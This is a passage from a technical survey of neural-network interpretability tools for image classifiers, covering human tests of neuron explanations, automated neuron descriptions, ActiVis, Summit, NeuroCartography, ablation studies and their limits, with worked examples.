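The same idea works for automatic naming. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes Clustered Compositional Explanations, which divides a neuron's activation range into five parts and finds a separate description for each. Each description is a logical combination of concepts, such as "dog or horse", so it can also cover more than one kind of content. However, someone must then interpret five descriptions per neuron, and those for weak activations may not describe anything a person would recognise.

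### Can people predict a neuron's response?

If top images explain a neuron, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with channels of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw some reference images that activated a channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. These were either photographs or synthetic images made by feature visualisation. Given two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, participants had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and participants who saw no reference images did little better.

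| Reference images | Participants | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest | 23 | 73% | 64% |

Participants predicted a neuron's responses to real photographs better from example photographs than from synthetic images in every condition, and in the first experiment they also answered almost four seconds faster. Synthetic images had no advantage in this test, although supporters of feature visualisation argue that they isolate what causes an activation. Experts did no better than people without experience of such networks. Adding the images that activate the neuron least improved accuracy, which anyone who displays neurons in this way can easily do.

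Borowski and colleagues designed the task to be as easy as possible and describe the results as an upper bound. Telling a channel's most activating images from its least activating ones requires only a rough idea of what the channel responds to, so a participant could score 92% without knowing how strongly it responds to the thousands of images in between.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on a much larger scale. Over 1,900 online participants gave more than 130,000 answers, and about 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks. The answers covered 767 units in nine networks, including two vision transformers. With photographs as references, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the vision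 transformers and ConvNeXt were somewhat harder.

The more important result came from a slightly harder version of the task, tested on two of the networks. The researchers kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from less extreme parts of the range, beginning with the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others do. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and came close to guessing with synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder version.

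The drop may occur because the less extreme images belong to a separate group with different content. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such groups in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes separate groups less likely but still possible, because cats and car bodies can produce overlapping ranges of activation. Whatever its cause, the drop supports the criticism of top images, since people learned from them how to recognise other extreme images but not much about the rest of the range.

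Tests like these are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. To avoid this cost, they tried to predict how well people understood a unit from its activations, but neither how concentrated its activation maps were nor how rarely it was active predicted this.

### Automated descriptions

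Since then, researchers have increasingly used models both to describe a neuron and to test the description. Some methods use CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, to choose a description from a vocabulary. Others have a language model that accepts images describe what the top-activating images share, so they don't need a fixed list of labelled concepts as Network Dissection does. *Beyond Top Activations* also describes MAIA, a system in which a language model can generate or edit images to test how the neuron's response changes.

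*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a simple version of this procedure for a model that takes images with text. For each feature, a language model sees up to five of the top-activating samples and writes one sentence about what activates it. In a separate step, a model receives the description with new samples, some that activate the feature and some random ones, and marks those that fit. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of marked samples that really activate the feature) with recall $R$ (the share of activating samples that the model marked):

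$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Overlaying heat maps on the samples typically raised F1 by about 0.2 in early results. This makes sense given Zeiler and Fergus's grass channel, where you couldn't tell from the photographs alone which part mattered.

Random negatives make the test lenient. Suppose a neuron responds only to Dalmatians and the description is "dogs". With ten Dalmatians and ten random images, one of which shows another breed, the model marks eleven images as matching the description. Precision is 10/11, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.95. If all ten negatives show other breeds, precision drops to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. The description is equally over-broad in both cases, so an F1 score means little unless the reader knows what the negatives were.

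Another way to obtain new images is to generate them from the description. *CoSy*, a scoring method, uses an image generator to do this and compares the neuron's activations on the generated images with those on control images. It reports an AUC, the probability that a random generated image activates the neuron more strongly than a random control image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to search for descriptions over repeated rounds, reports these scores next to those of older methods. For one neuron, its best description was "hen", with an AUC of 0.96 and an activation score of 1.48. "Feather boa" came second with an activation score of 1.36, but the summary "feathers", which might seem the most natural name for what the two share, scored only 0.26. A plausible summary of good descriptions can therefore be a poor description, so it should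 be tested separately.

These procedures need only a number for each image, so they are not limited to single neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit broadly enough to include weighted sums of neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) extends the approach to neurons in the monkey visual system. It uses models that predict a cell's response, so researchers can screen millions of images, far more than they could show an animal. It then turns the pattern of responses into a verbal description and checks that description with generated images.

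A high AUC or F1 shows that a description separates activating images from ordinary ones. A description can score well on either measure even if it can't be used to predict which of two moderately activating images will produce the stronger response. Testing that would require new images from the whole activation range, including the part just below the extreme, where participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' study began to fail.

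## ActiVis: tables of average activations

Ranking images shows what one neuron responds to, but many questions concern how a whole layer responds to groups of images. For instance, someone might ask which neurons respond differently to dogs that a network recognises and dogs that it mistakes for cats. ActiVis, which Kahng and colleagues developed at Facebook, displays such comparisons in a table. Each row is a single input or a subset of inputs, and each column is a neuron. Each cell contains a circle that is darker for stronger activations. For a subset, the circle shows the neuron's average activation.

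The team began in April 2016 and spent about a year designing ActiVis, with help from over 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists. Some of these colleagues checked a model by following how it handled each of a set of familiar test cases. Others worked with items made up of thousands of numbers. Because single items were hard to interpret, they preferred to compare groups, such as articles on different topics. The first version of ActiVis showed only one input's activations at a time. The final version shows single inputs and subsets in the same format, so a user can place a misclassified input next to the averages for its true class and for the class the model chose.

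### Computing the averages

The program starts from two matrices. The membership matrix $S$ has a row for each image and a column for each subset, with a 1 where the image belongs to the subset and a 0 elsewhere. The activation matrix $A$ has a row for each image and a column for each neuron. Multiplying the transpose of $S$ by $A$ adds up each neuron's activations over each subset, and dividing by the number of images $n_g$ in subset $g$ gives the average for neuron $k$:

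$$M_{gk}=\frac{1}{n_g}\,(S^{\mathsf T}A)_{gk}=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_i S_{ig}A_{ik}$$

Suppose that images 1 and 2 show dogs, that image 3 shows a cat, and that all three are outdoor photographs. The first column of $S$ stands for "dogs" and the second for "outdoors". With two neurons, the matrices might be

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&1\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^{\mathsf T}A=\begin{pmatrix}6&1\\6&6\end{pmatrix}$$

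The top left entry of the product is 1 × 4 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 6. Dividing the first row by 2 and the second by 3 gives the numbers the table shows as circles.

| Subset | Images | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Outdoors | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Neuron 1's activations total 6 in both subsets because its activation for the cat is 0. Only the averages show that it responds more strongly to the dogs. An image can belong to several subsets, as both dogs do here.

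The product takes one multiplication for every combination of image, subset and neuron, so doubling only the number of images doubles the time. Comparing images in pairs scales much worse, because doubling the number of images roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Kahng and colleagues found that computing the table takes about as long as testing the model, and one of the datasets they tried had 5 million training examples. To save time and storage, ActiVis computes activations only for layers that developers choose in advance. Adding a subset is slower than viewing an existing one because the program has to load the data and check which items belong.

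### Sorting the columns and looking inside a subset

The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so the dark circles in an unsorted table are scattered along each row. ActiVis can sort the columns by each neuron's average activation for one class. The row for that class then fades from dark to light, and any other row that fades similarly is easy to spot.

Kahng and colleagues' main example is a text classifier that sorts questions into six classes by the type of answer they need, such as a location, a number or a description. The data are 5,500 questions from TREC, a public collection. When Kahng and colleagues sorted the neurons by average activation for location questions, two of the individual questions in the table had much the same pattern as the location class.

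A t-SNE plot next to the table shows one dot for each input, coloured by its true class. Pointing at a subset's row highlights its dots, and clicking a dot adds that input to the table as a new row. The team added the plot because one researcher wanted more detail about each neuron than its average. They first tried adding variances and distributions, but other researchers warned that these could mislead because they might miss patterns that involve many neurons. The t-SNE plot uses whole activation vectors, so it can show whether a subset forms one group or is mixed with others. The user has to go back to the table to find out which neurons are responsible for the pattern.

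Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user examining the last hidden layer of the question classifier. The rows for the six classes look clearly different, which suggests that the network separates them well, but in the plot the dots of different classes overlap. She finds that the model mistakes many questions about numbers for requests for descriptions. Many of these begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She adds two correctly classified questions and two misclassified ones to the table, and their activations differ greatly. She then creates a subset of all questions beginning with "What is" and sees no clear pattern in its row. She concludes that the model may not have learned to tell different uses of the phrase apart.

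The last step is the weakest because the subset mixes questions from several classes, so its average would probably look blurred even if the network classified them all correctly. The misclassified questions are better evidence, though there are only two.

All of this evidence comes from text, as does the user evaluation of ActiVis. Two software engineers and a data scientist at Facebook each spent 60 minutes exploring their own text models while thinking aloud. The data scientist noticed that some texts with very different content produced unexpectedly similar activations. She also found neurons that did not respond at all, and decided to change her training settings. The sessions suggest that practitioners find the table useful, but the team did not measure whether it leads them to correct conclusions or better models. They also did not compare ActiVis with another tool.

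### From sentences to images

The table needs one number per neuron for each image. A fully connected layer gives this number directly, but in a convolutional layer each channel must first be reduced to a single number. Researchers still use the mean over all patches for this purpose in vision transformers. The 2026 paper *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses this mean to rank images by how strongly they activate a neuron.

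If the summary is a mean, each cell for a subset is an average of averages, so a strong response in a small area and a weak response across the whole map can also produce the same value there. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) suggest keeping the standard deviation of each map as well as its mean. This distinguishes the two cases but requires storing a second number for every channel.

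To make neurons with different ranges comparable, they also divide each neuron's activations by its largest absolute value over all the images, which keeps zero at zero. In a table of averages, this would stop a few neurons with large ranges from taking up all the dark shades. But it would also make weak neurons look as active as strong ones, as separate colour scales do for activation maps.

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues count ActiVis among the methods that lack detail about single channels or inputs. That seems a little unfair, since the columns of its table can be channels and the rows can be single images. But the table doesn't show activation maps, so a user can't see where in an image a channel responded.

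Choosing subsets is also harder with images than with questions, because a user can't search photographs for a phrase like "What is". Class labels, predicted classes and misclassifications are the easiest to use, because they are already available. For other subsets, Kahng and colleagues suggest running an object recogniser and grouping the images by what it finds, such as those that contain a dog. Any mistakes by the recogniser then put images in the wrong subset.

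Bäuerle and colleagues instead use a clustering algorithm to group images with similar activation vectors. This can reveal groups that nobody thought to look for. But because the algorithm groups images by their activations, the rows in a table of group averages will differ even if the groups mean nothing to a person.

The evidence from images comes from an earlier system, CNNVis, which Liu, Shi and colleagues built with a team of experts. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes it. Like ActiVis, CNNVis averages each neuron's activations over each class, but its table has neurons as rows and classes as columns. The experts tried it on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes.

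In one case study, an expert compared a network with a version that had a quarter as many neurons per layer. The smaller network's error rate was 17.39%, compared with 11.33% for the original. In the smaller network's last convolutional layer, he found a neuron whose average activation was similar for cars and trucks, and concluded that the neuron could hardly distinguish the two classes.

Another expert used CNNVis to find out why a network had stopped improving during training. The table contained whole groups of neurons with an average of zero for every class, and their share grew towards the later layers. Because these neurons used ReLU, an average of zero means every activation was zero. The expert traced the problem to mostly negative weights. He added batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values before each ReLU, and the network then trained to an average error of 9.43%. This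 is stronger evidence for tables of averages than the ActiVis sessions, because the diagnosis led to a repair that worked. But it is a single case, and the expert had helped the developers work out what CNNVis should do.

### What an average hides

The conclusion about cars and trucks is less secure. Suppose one neuron has activations of 0 and 10 for two images, and another has 5 for both. Both have a mean of 5, so the table shows two identical circles, although only the first neuron distinguishes the images. Equal averages for two classes can be just as misleading. If a neuron's activation were either 0 or 10 for every car and always 5 for a truck, its average could be the same for both classes, yet its activation would identify the class every time.

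Real neurons show a similar effect. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) examined the 64 neurons in the last dense (fully connected) layer of a network that recognises scenes. They labelled the neurons automatically and checked each label by comparing the neuron's activations for photographs of the labelled thing with its activations for other images. The neuron labelled "cars" had a mean activation of 1.15 for photographs of cars and 0.50 for the other images. Its median for the other images was 0.00, so at least half of them produced no response and the rest averaged about 1 or more, close to the mean for cars. In a table of averages, the neuron would seem to respond about half as strongly to everything other than cars.

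How much an average hides depends on how the activations are distributed. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found that a language model neuron's activations for one topic usually form a single, roughly bell-shaped hump. In a Llama model, between 91% and nearly 100% of neurons, depending on the dataset, stayed within a 10% margin of a normal distribution. The mean and standard deviation describe such a neuron well, so Haider and colleagues assign each topic a range around its mean, with the width set by the standard deviation. Their result comes from text, and the values they studied can be negative. In an image network with ReLU, many activations are exactly zero, as with the "cars" neuron, so there is less reason to expect a single hump.

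Despite this weakness, researchers still compare groups of images by their averages. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) does so after subtracting the overall average.

### Comparing whole distributions

One way to avoid the problem is to plot all the activations instead of averaging them. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visualisation tools, suggests comparing the distributions of activations for different groups. *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) presents a system that does this.

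NeuralDivergence draws a horizontal bar for each neuron, with activation increasing along its length. It divides the bar into bins and makes a bin more opaque when more images of the class fall into it. For example, activations of 0 and 10 produce two faint marks at opposite ends, while two activations of 5 produce one darker mark in the middle. A single image appears as a dot. Users choose which layers and classes to display, and they can add an original image and an adversarially altered version of it. They can sort the neurons by a class's median activation, one image's activation, or the difference between any two of these.

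Park and colleagues demonstrate the system with an invented security analyst who is studying a VGG-16 network. The network classifies 93% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly but labels a cat "dog" after an attacker changes one pixel. In the last two layers she selects, the bars for cats and dogs look alike. She sorts the neurons by their activations for the altered image and sees that this image's dots lie far from where most dogs fall. The original image's dots mostly lie where other cats fall. This makes her wonder whether the gap between an image's activations and those typical of its predicted class could be used to detect attacks.

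A single pair of images can't show whether the gap is specific to attacked images. The analyst also compares the altured image with a class it doesn't belong to, but the original with its own class. An unaltered cat image that the network mistook for a dog might differ just as much from the dog images, and the gap would then be a sign of errors in general. Testing this would require many attacked images and many ordinary mistakes. Park and colleagues present no such test and no user study, and they describe the system as still in development.

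The bars also treat every neuron separately. Suppose two neurons each give 10 for half of the images and 0 for the other half. Their bars look the same whether they respond to the same half or to opposite halves. The researchers at Facebook were afraid of missing this kind of pattern, which the t-SNE plot in ActiVis can still show.

Later work on adversarial images uses parts of the analyst's idea. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021) follows an original image and its altered copy through the layers of a small network. It plots both next to images from the correct class and the class the network chose, which makes the comparison more balanced.

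*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) again compares average activations. Before anyone uses the network, the method divides a class's unaltered test images into small sets and averages the activation vectors within each set. It then compares each average with that of randomly chosen training images using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of proportions differ. The method calculates the divergence in both directions and averages the two results. Using many small sets preserves some of the variation that a single average would hide.

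With enough pairs of images, a statistical test can replace visual inspection. Sen Sarma and colleagues used image generators to make counterparts of real photographs, showing the same type of scene and the same objects. They subtracted the activations within each pair and applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences. This test ranks the differences by size and checks whether they tend to be positive or negative, so a few extreme values affect it less than they would affect a mean.

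For neurons whose label matched an object in the photograph, the real image produced a higher activation than the generated one in 65.7% of comparisons when the generator worked from text alone, and in 74.0% when it also started from the photograph. These comparisons excluded cases in which either activation was zero.

Sen Sarma and colleagues also report much higher figures, 95.9% and 92.4%, for neurons that the real photograph activated to at least 80% of their maximum. But choosing neurons this way favours the real photographs, because if an image already brings a neuron close to its maximum, almost any second image, real or generated, will activate it less.

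## Summit: counting the strongest channels for each class

One image with a very large activation can raise a channel's average for a class even if the channel barely responds to the rest of the class. Summit, a system by Hohman and colleagues, reduces this problem by counting images. It selects the channels that respond most strongly to each image, then counts how many images in each class each channel was selected for. This produces a table of counts, instead of averages, for each class and channel. Hohman and colleagues applied Summit to GoogLeNet, which they call InceptionV1, using ImageNet's 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. A second step links channels in successive layers and draws a graph for each class.

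### Two ways to select channels

Summit first passes every image through the network and reduces each activation map to its maximum. This gives a matrix $Z$ for each layer, where $Z_{ij}$ is the maximum activation of channel $j$ for image $i$. Hohman and colleagues describe two rules for choosing an image's strongest channels.

The simpler rule takes the $k$ channels with the highest values, but the same $k$ doesn't suit every image. If one channel is far stronger than the rest, the rule still adds $k-1$ weak ones, and if twenty channels are about equally strong, it leaves most of them out.

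The other rule adapts to the image. It divides each value by the image's total over all channels in the layer, so that every channel has a share:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{Z_{ij}}{\sum_m Z_{im}}$$

Summit then goes down the list from the largest share and selects channels until their shares add up to more than 3% of the total activation. If a layer had 500 equally active channels, each would have a share of 0.2% and the rule would select about fifteen. If the strongest channels had shares of 1%, it would select only three or four. Hohman and colleagues chose this rule because a few channels usually had much higher maximum activations than the rest.

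With either rule, $A_{cj}$ is the number of images in class $c$ for which the program selected channel $j$. For example, suppose a class has four images and a layer has four channels. A 3% threshold would be too low for so few channels, so this example uses 50%.

| Image | Maximum of channels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Top two channels | Channels up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
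| 3 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 37, 0 | 3, 1 | 3 |

In image 1, channel 1 has 70% of the total and passes the threshold alone. In image 2 it has only 40%, so the rule adds channel 2. (The paper's formula stops just before the threshold, while its explanation in words stops just after. The example follows the words. In a large layer the difference is one channel per image.) Adding up the selections gives the counts:

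| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count, top two | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Count, up to 50% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average activation | 4 | 2.5 | 10.25 | 0.75 |

### What a count ignores

Channel 3 has by far the highest average only because of image 4, and it ranks third by both counts. If its activation for image 4 were 370 instead of 37, the average would rise to 93.5 and the counts would stay the same. A single image can change a count by at most one, which hardly matters in a class with a thousand images.

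The counts don't reflect how strongly a channel responds. Channel 1 is counted once for image 1, where it has 70% of the activation, and once for image 3, where it has 30%. The counts also leave out every channel below the cut. Channel 4 responds to two of the images, but its count is zero, the same as if it had never responded. A channel that always fell just below the cut for one class, and was inactive for all others, would identify that class perfectly but never appear in the table.

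Counting also compares different channels, although their activations have no common unit. A channel whose values are generally high will be among the strongest for almost any image. The rule based on shares can't correct for this, because it divides the values of all of an image's channels by the same total. Hohman and colleagues found five channels with generally high values in two early layers, including one that responds to the frame of the image. They removed them and recomputed the results.

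### From counts to a graph for each class

The counts treat every layer separately, so they don't show how channels in one layer affect those in the next. Since a filter adds up contributions from every channel of the previous layer, Summit takes the maximum of each contribution before the addition. For channel $i$ of the previous layer, with activation map $X_i$ and filter slice $K_i^{(j)}$ (the weights for that channel), the influence on channel $j$ is

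$$L_{ij}=\max_{\text{positions}}\big(X_i * K_i^{(j)}\big)$$

where $*$ stands for sliding the slice across the map. For each image and each channel $j$, Summit records the five channels with the greatest influence. It then counts, for each class, how many images put channel $i$ among the top five for channel $j$. Here Hohman and colleagues used a fixed number because influence values were less often concentrated in a few channels.

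The maximum can be misleading. Suppose channel $i$'s largest contribution to channel $j$ is 3, at a position where the other channels contribute −5 in total. The sum is −2, which ReLU turns into zero, but the influence of channel $i$ is still 3. The measure also misses channels that mainly suppress others, because their contributions are negative.

The channels and their influence counts form a graph for each class, with a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand connections. To find its most important part, Summit uses Personalized PageRank, a variant of an algorithm for ranking the nodes of a network. One can picture it as a random walk. At each step, the walk either follows a connection, with heavily weighted ones more likely, or jumps to a channel chosen in proportion to its count. A channel's score is the share of time that the walk spends there in the long run:

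$$r_v=(1-\alpha)\,q_v+\alpha\sum_u r_u\,\frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_t w_{ut}}$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the connection from $u$ to $v$, $\alpha$ is the probability of following a connection, and $q_v$ is the probability of jumping to $v$. Before computing the jump probabilities, Summit divides each layer's counts by the largest count in that layer. Otherwise the first and last layers would score too low, since they have neighbours on only one side.

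After 100 iterations, which take about 30 seconds per class, Summit selects channels in each layer, starting with the highest-scoring, until they account for 7.5% of the layer's total score. It draws each channel as a feature visualisation, sized by its count, and uses thicker lines for connections that more images share. Pointing at a channel brings up ten image patches that activate it strongly. Processing all 1,000 classes took less than 24 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors.

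The graph ends at the last convolutional block, and its calculation doesn't use the weights that lead from there to the class scores. The class only determines which images are used. A channel can therefore be prominent in the graph for "tench" because tench photographs activate it, even if it has no effect on the network's score for "tench".

### Tench, lionfish and bears

The tench, a yellow-brown fish that GoogLeNet classifies accurately, is Hohman and colleagues' main example. The early layers of the tench graph contain no channels for fish or water but many for fingers, hands and people. Channels for fish and scales first appear in a middle layer, and they respond to the body of the fish, not its eyes, face or fins. Many of the image patches that activate them show fingers holding a fish. The researchers found that most tench photographs in the training data show a person holding the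 fish, and they concluded that the network recognises a tench partly by the person.

Summit uses the lionfish for comparison, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. The lionfish graph has no channels for people and few for parts of fish. It contains mostly channels for textures, such as stripes and quills, until a channel for orange fish in water appears near the end.

The comparison supports the explanation that the hands come from the photographs, but it doesn't establish that the network uses them. If most tench photographs show hands, hand channels will have high counts whether or not the network uses the hands to identify tench. Better evidence comes from other networks, described in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). These compute the evidence for each class from small patches of an image, so each patch's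 contribution can be measured. The patches that counted most towards "tench" often showed fingers in front of a greenish background.

*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (2021) found that human faces were highly relevant to the class "tench" in ResNet-101. It used TCAV, which tests whether moving a layer's activations towards a concept raises a class's score. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) altered images until a classifier favoured a chosen class. When that class was "tench", human fingers and faces appeared.

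However, a network may use hands as evidence without needing them. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested whether a model would do badly on tench without people. On photographs from Google Images, the model recognised 40 of 40 tench that people were holding and 39 of 40 in a net, but its accuracy dropped on tench underwater. "Tench without people" therefore described the weakness too broadly. The class graph could not have revealed this because it combines all the photographs.

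Hohman and colleagues also compared two similar classes, black bears and brown bears, by looking for channels that appear in both graphs. In a middle layer, the classes share many channels. Nearer the output, they have separate channels for black fur, brown fur and each bear's face, though some channels still respond to bears in general. The researchers infer that GoogLeNet separates the two mainly by colour, as a person might. This is plausible, but the graphs would probably look the same if the network relied on the shape of the face and the fur channels responded to colour without affecting the classification. A simple test would be to recolour the photographs and see whether the predicted class changes.

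Summit also uses the counts to compare all 1,000 classes, ranking them by cosine similarity and plotting them with UMAP, one layer at a time. "Horsecart" lies near machines such as harvesters and snowplows in early layers, near bison and oxen in middle layers, and near machines again in the final layers. The class's graph contains channels for both wheels and horses, which may explain the shift.

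Summit displays one class graph at a time, so the user has to compare graphs by eye. Hohman and colleagues showed the system to researchers in industry and government laboratories and planned long-term studies, but their 2019 paper includes no user evaluation.

### NeuroCartography: grouping neurons that respond alike

A class graph can contain several channels that respond to much the same thing, such as dog faces, and a user who inspects them one by one may not notice the overlap. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) finds such channels automatically and displays them as one node. Like Summit, it uses GoogLeNet and ImageNet, and it groups only channels in the same layer.

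The grouping has two stages. The first collects the 200 images that activate each neuron most strongly, again by the maximum. For neurons $i$ and $j$ with image sets $T_i$ and $T_j$, the similarity is the IoU of the two sets, the same ratio that Network Dissection uses for image regions:

$$J(i,j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i\cup T_j|}$$

Two neurons that share 100 of their 200 images have a similarity of 100/300, or one third. Computing this for every pair would be slow, so the program uses random hashing. It shuffles the numbering of all the images and gives each neuron the lowest number in its set. The probability that two neurons get the same number is exactly $J$. The program repeats this to produce 2,000 bands of three numbers each, and puts two neurons in the same group if all three numbers match in at least one band. The probability of that is

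$$1-(1-J^3)^{2000}$$

This is about 86% for neurons that share 36 of their 200 images and about 3% for neurons that share ten. The first stage therefore accepts fairly weak matches, but its running time grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

Neurons that share top images may still detect different things, because cars and roads, for example, often appear in the same photographs. The second stage checks whether the neurons respond at the same positions. It samples up to 100 of a group's top images and marks every position where a neuron's activation is above zero. For each image, it compares two neurons' marked areas by their intersection over union (IoU), again using hashing. Comparing the areas position by position is reasonable because both come from the same image.

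Channels that detect curves shared many top images, so the first stage grouped them. The second stage separated them because each responds to a different orientation and is therefore active at different places.

The second stage is strict for any one image. If the marked areas overlap by 90%, the chance of a match is about 99%, but at 50% overlap it is below 0.1%. However, two neurons are grouped if they match in just one image, so a coincidental match could group neurons that differ in other images.

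Park and colleagues tested the groups with 244 online participants, who gave 3,374 judgements. Each task showed example image patches for six neurons. Either five came from one group and the sixth was chosen at random, or all six were chosen at random. Participants selected the neurons they thought belonged together, if any, and wrote a short label for them. NeuroCartography had produced some of the groups, and people had picked the others by hand.

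| Source of the neurons | False positives | AUC | Similarity of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by hand | 6.1% | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| NeuroCartography | 11.8% | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Random | 30.6% | not applicable | not applicable |

A false positive means a participant included a neuron that didn't belong. The AUC measures how well the share of participants who included a neuron separates true members from intruders. The last column shows how similar in meaning the labels that different people gave the same group were, as scored by a language model. By comparison, labels for different groups averaged 0.30.

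People could therefore recognise most of the automatic groups, though not as reliably as those picked by hand. The 30.6% for random neurons suggests that people readily see patterns in unrelated patches. But the intruders came from anywhere in the network, so an edge detector might have stood out among five channels for dog faces. Intruders from the same layer would have made the test harder.

The example patches also come from the top of each neuron's activation range, so they can hide the fact that a neuron is polysemantic. Park and colleagues mention a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. NeuroCartography can't split that neuron between groups.

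### Does a frequently strong channel matter?

A high count means that a channel often responds strongly to a class. To find out whether the network relies on that channel, researchers can switch it off (ablation) and measure what changes, as Bau and colleagues did with the channels for "ski resort".

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed one channel at a time by setting its weights and constant to zero. They studied AlexNet and ResNet-18, each trained once on ImageNet and once on scenes. In the AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a conv5 channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Removing a channel for waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 channels,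 removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

These drops are the largest among 365 classes, so some of the smaller ones may be due to chance. But in the examples, the classes with the largest drops closely matched the channel's top images, which chance wouldn't explain. Overall accuracy alone would barely show the effect.

Activations are still an imperfect guide to which channels matter. A common measure, class selectivity, compares a channel's mean activation $\bar a_c$ for one class with its mean $\bar a_{\text{other}}$ for all other classes:

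$$\frac{\bar a_c-\bar a_{\text{other}}}{\bar a_c+\bar a_{\text{other}}}$$

Zhou and colleagues found that more selective channels tended to cause larger drops in their worst-affected class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) found the same tendency, but the correlation was only about 0.22 in absolute value. Many highly selective neurons were unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that the class that suffers isn't always the one the neuron is selective for, and that gains in other classes can hide the damage.

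One reason is that a strong activation can count against a class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each channel in ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the network's top-ranked class. It used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over several steps from a baseline to the actual values. Fewer channels contributed substantially than were active, and some active channels lowered the score.

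Melander and colleagues then grouped channels that tended to contribute together and switched off the most important ones for each class. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy for the "black widow" spider class and left other classes largely unaffected. Stopping the network from recognising a class took fewer ablations with groups based on contributions than with groups based on activations. They didn't test Summit's counts, but the result suggests that counting contributions instead of activations would produce better class graphs.

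To test the tench example, researchers could switch off the channel for hands holding fish and measure accuracy separately on tench in hands, in nets and underwater. If accuracy fell only for fish in hands, the network would be using the channel as Hohman and colleagues suppose. If nothing changed, other channels might be detecting the same thing, so the experiment should also remove whole groups like those in NeuroCartography. Zhou and colleagues found that removing several channels together lowers accuracy much more than removing one. Removing the five channels most important to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random channels had almost no effect.

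More recent methods use such tests to build class graphs. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracts these graphs from vision transformers using 128 correctly classified images per class. Each image is paired with a copy in which software has removed the object and filled in the background. The method replaces activations from one version with those from the other and keeps the connections that matter for the class score, aiming to preserve over 80% of the model's performance.

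A connection in such a graph has passed a test of its effect, which Summit's connections have not. The choice of counterpart image still limits what the graph can show. If software removed a tench but left the hands in place, the hand channels would respond similarly to both versions. Swapping their activations would change little, so the graph could omit the hand feature that made the tench example interesting.

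## Activation Atlas and TopoAct: maps of many activation vectors

Summit starts from class labels, so it can only compare groups that someone has already named. One can instead ignore the labels, place activation vectors on a plane so that similar ones are close together, and see which groups form. Karpathy did this for 50,000 ImageNet validation images in *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* (2014). He recorded each image's activation vector in a fully connected layer, a list of 4,096 numbers with no spatial positions, and laid the images out with t-SNE.

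A flat layout can't exactly preserve the distances between vectors of 4,096 numbers, so Karpathy drew one version with coloured seams between neighbouring images. A bright red seam means that two images are side by side on the page although their full vectors are far apart.

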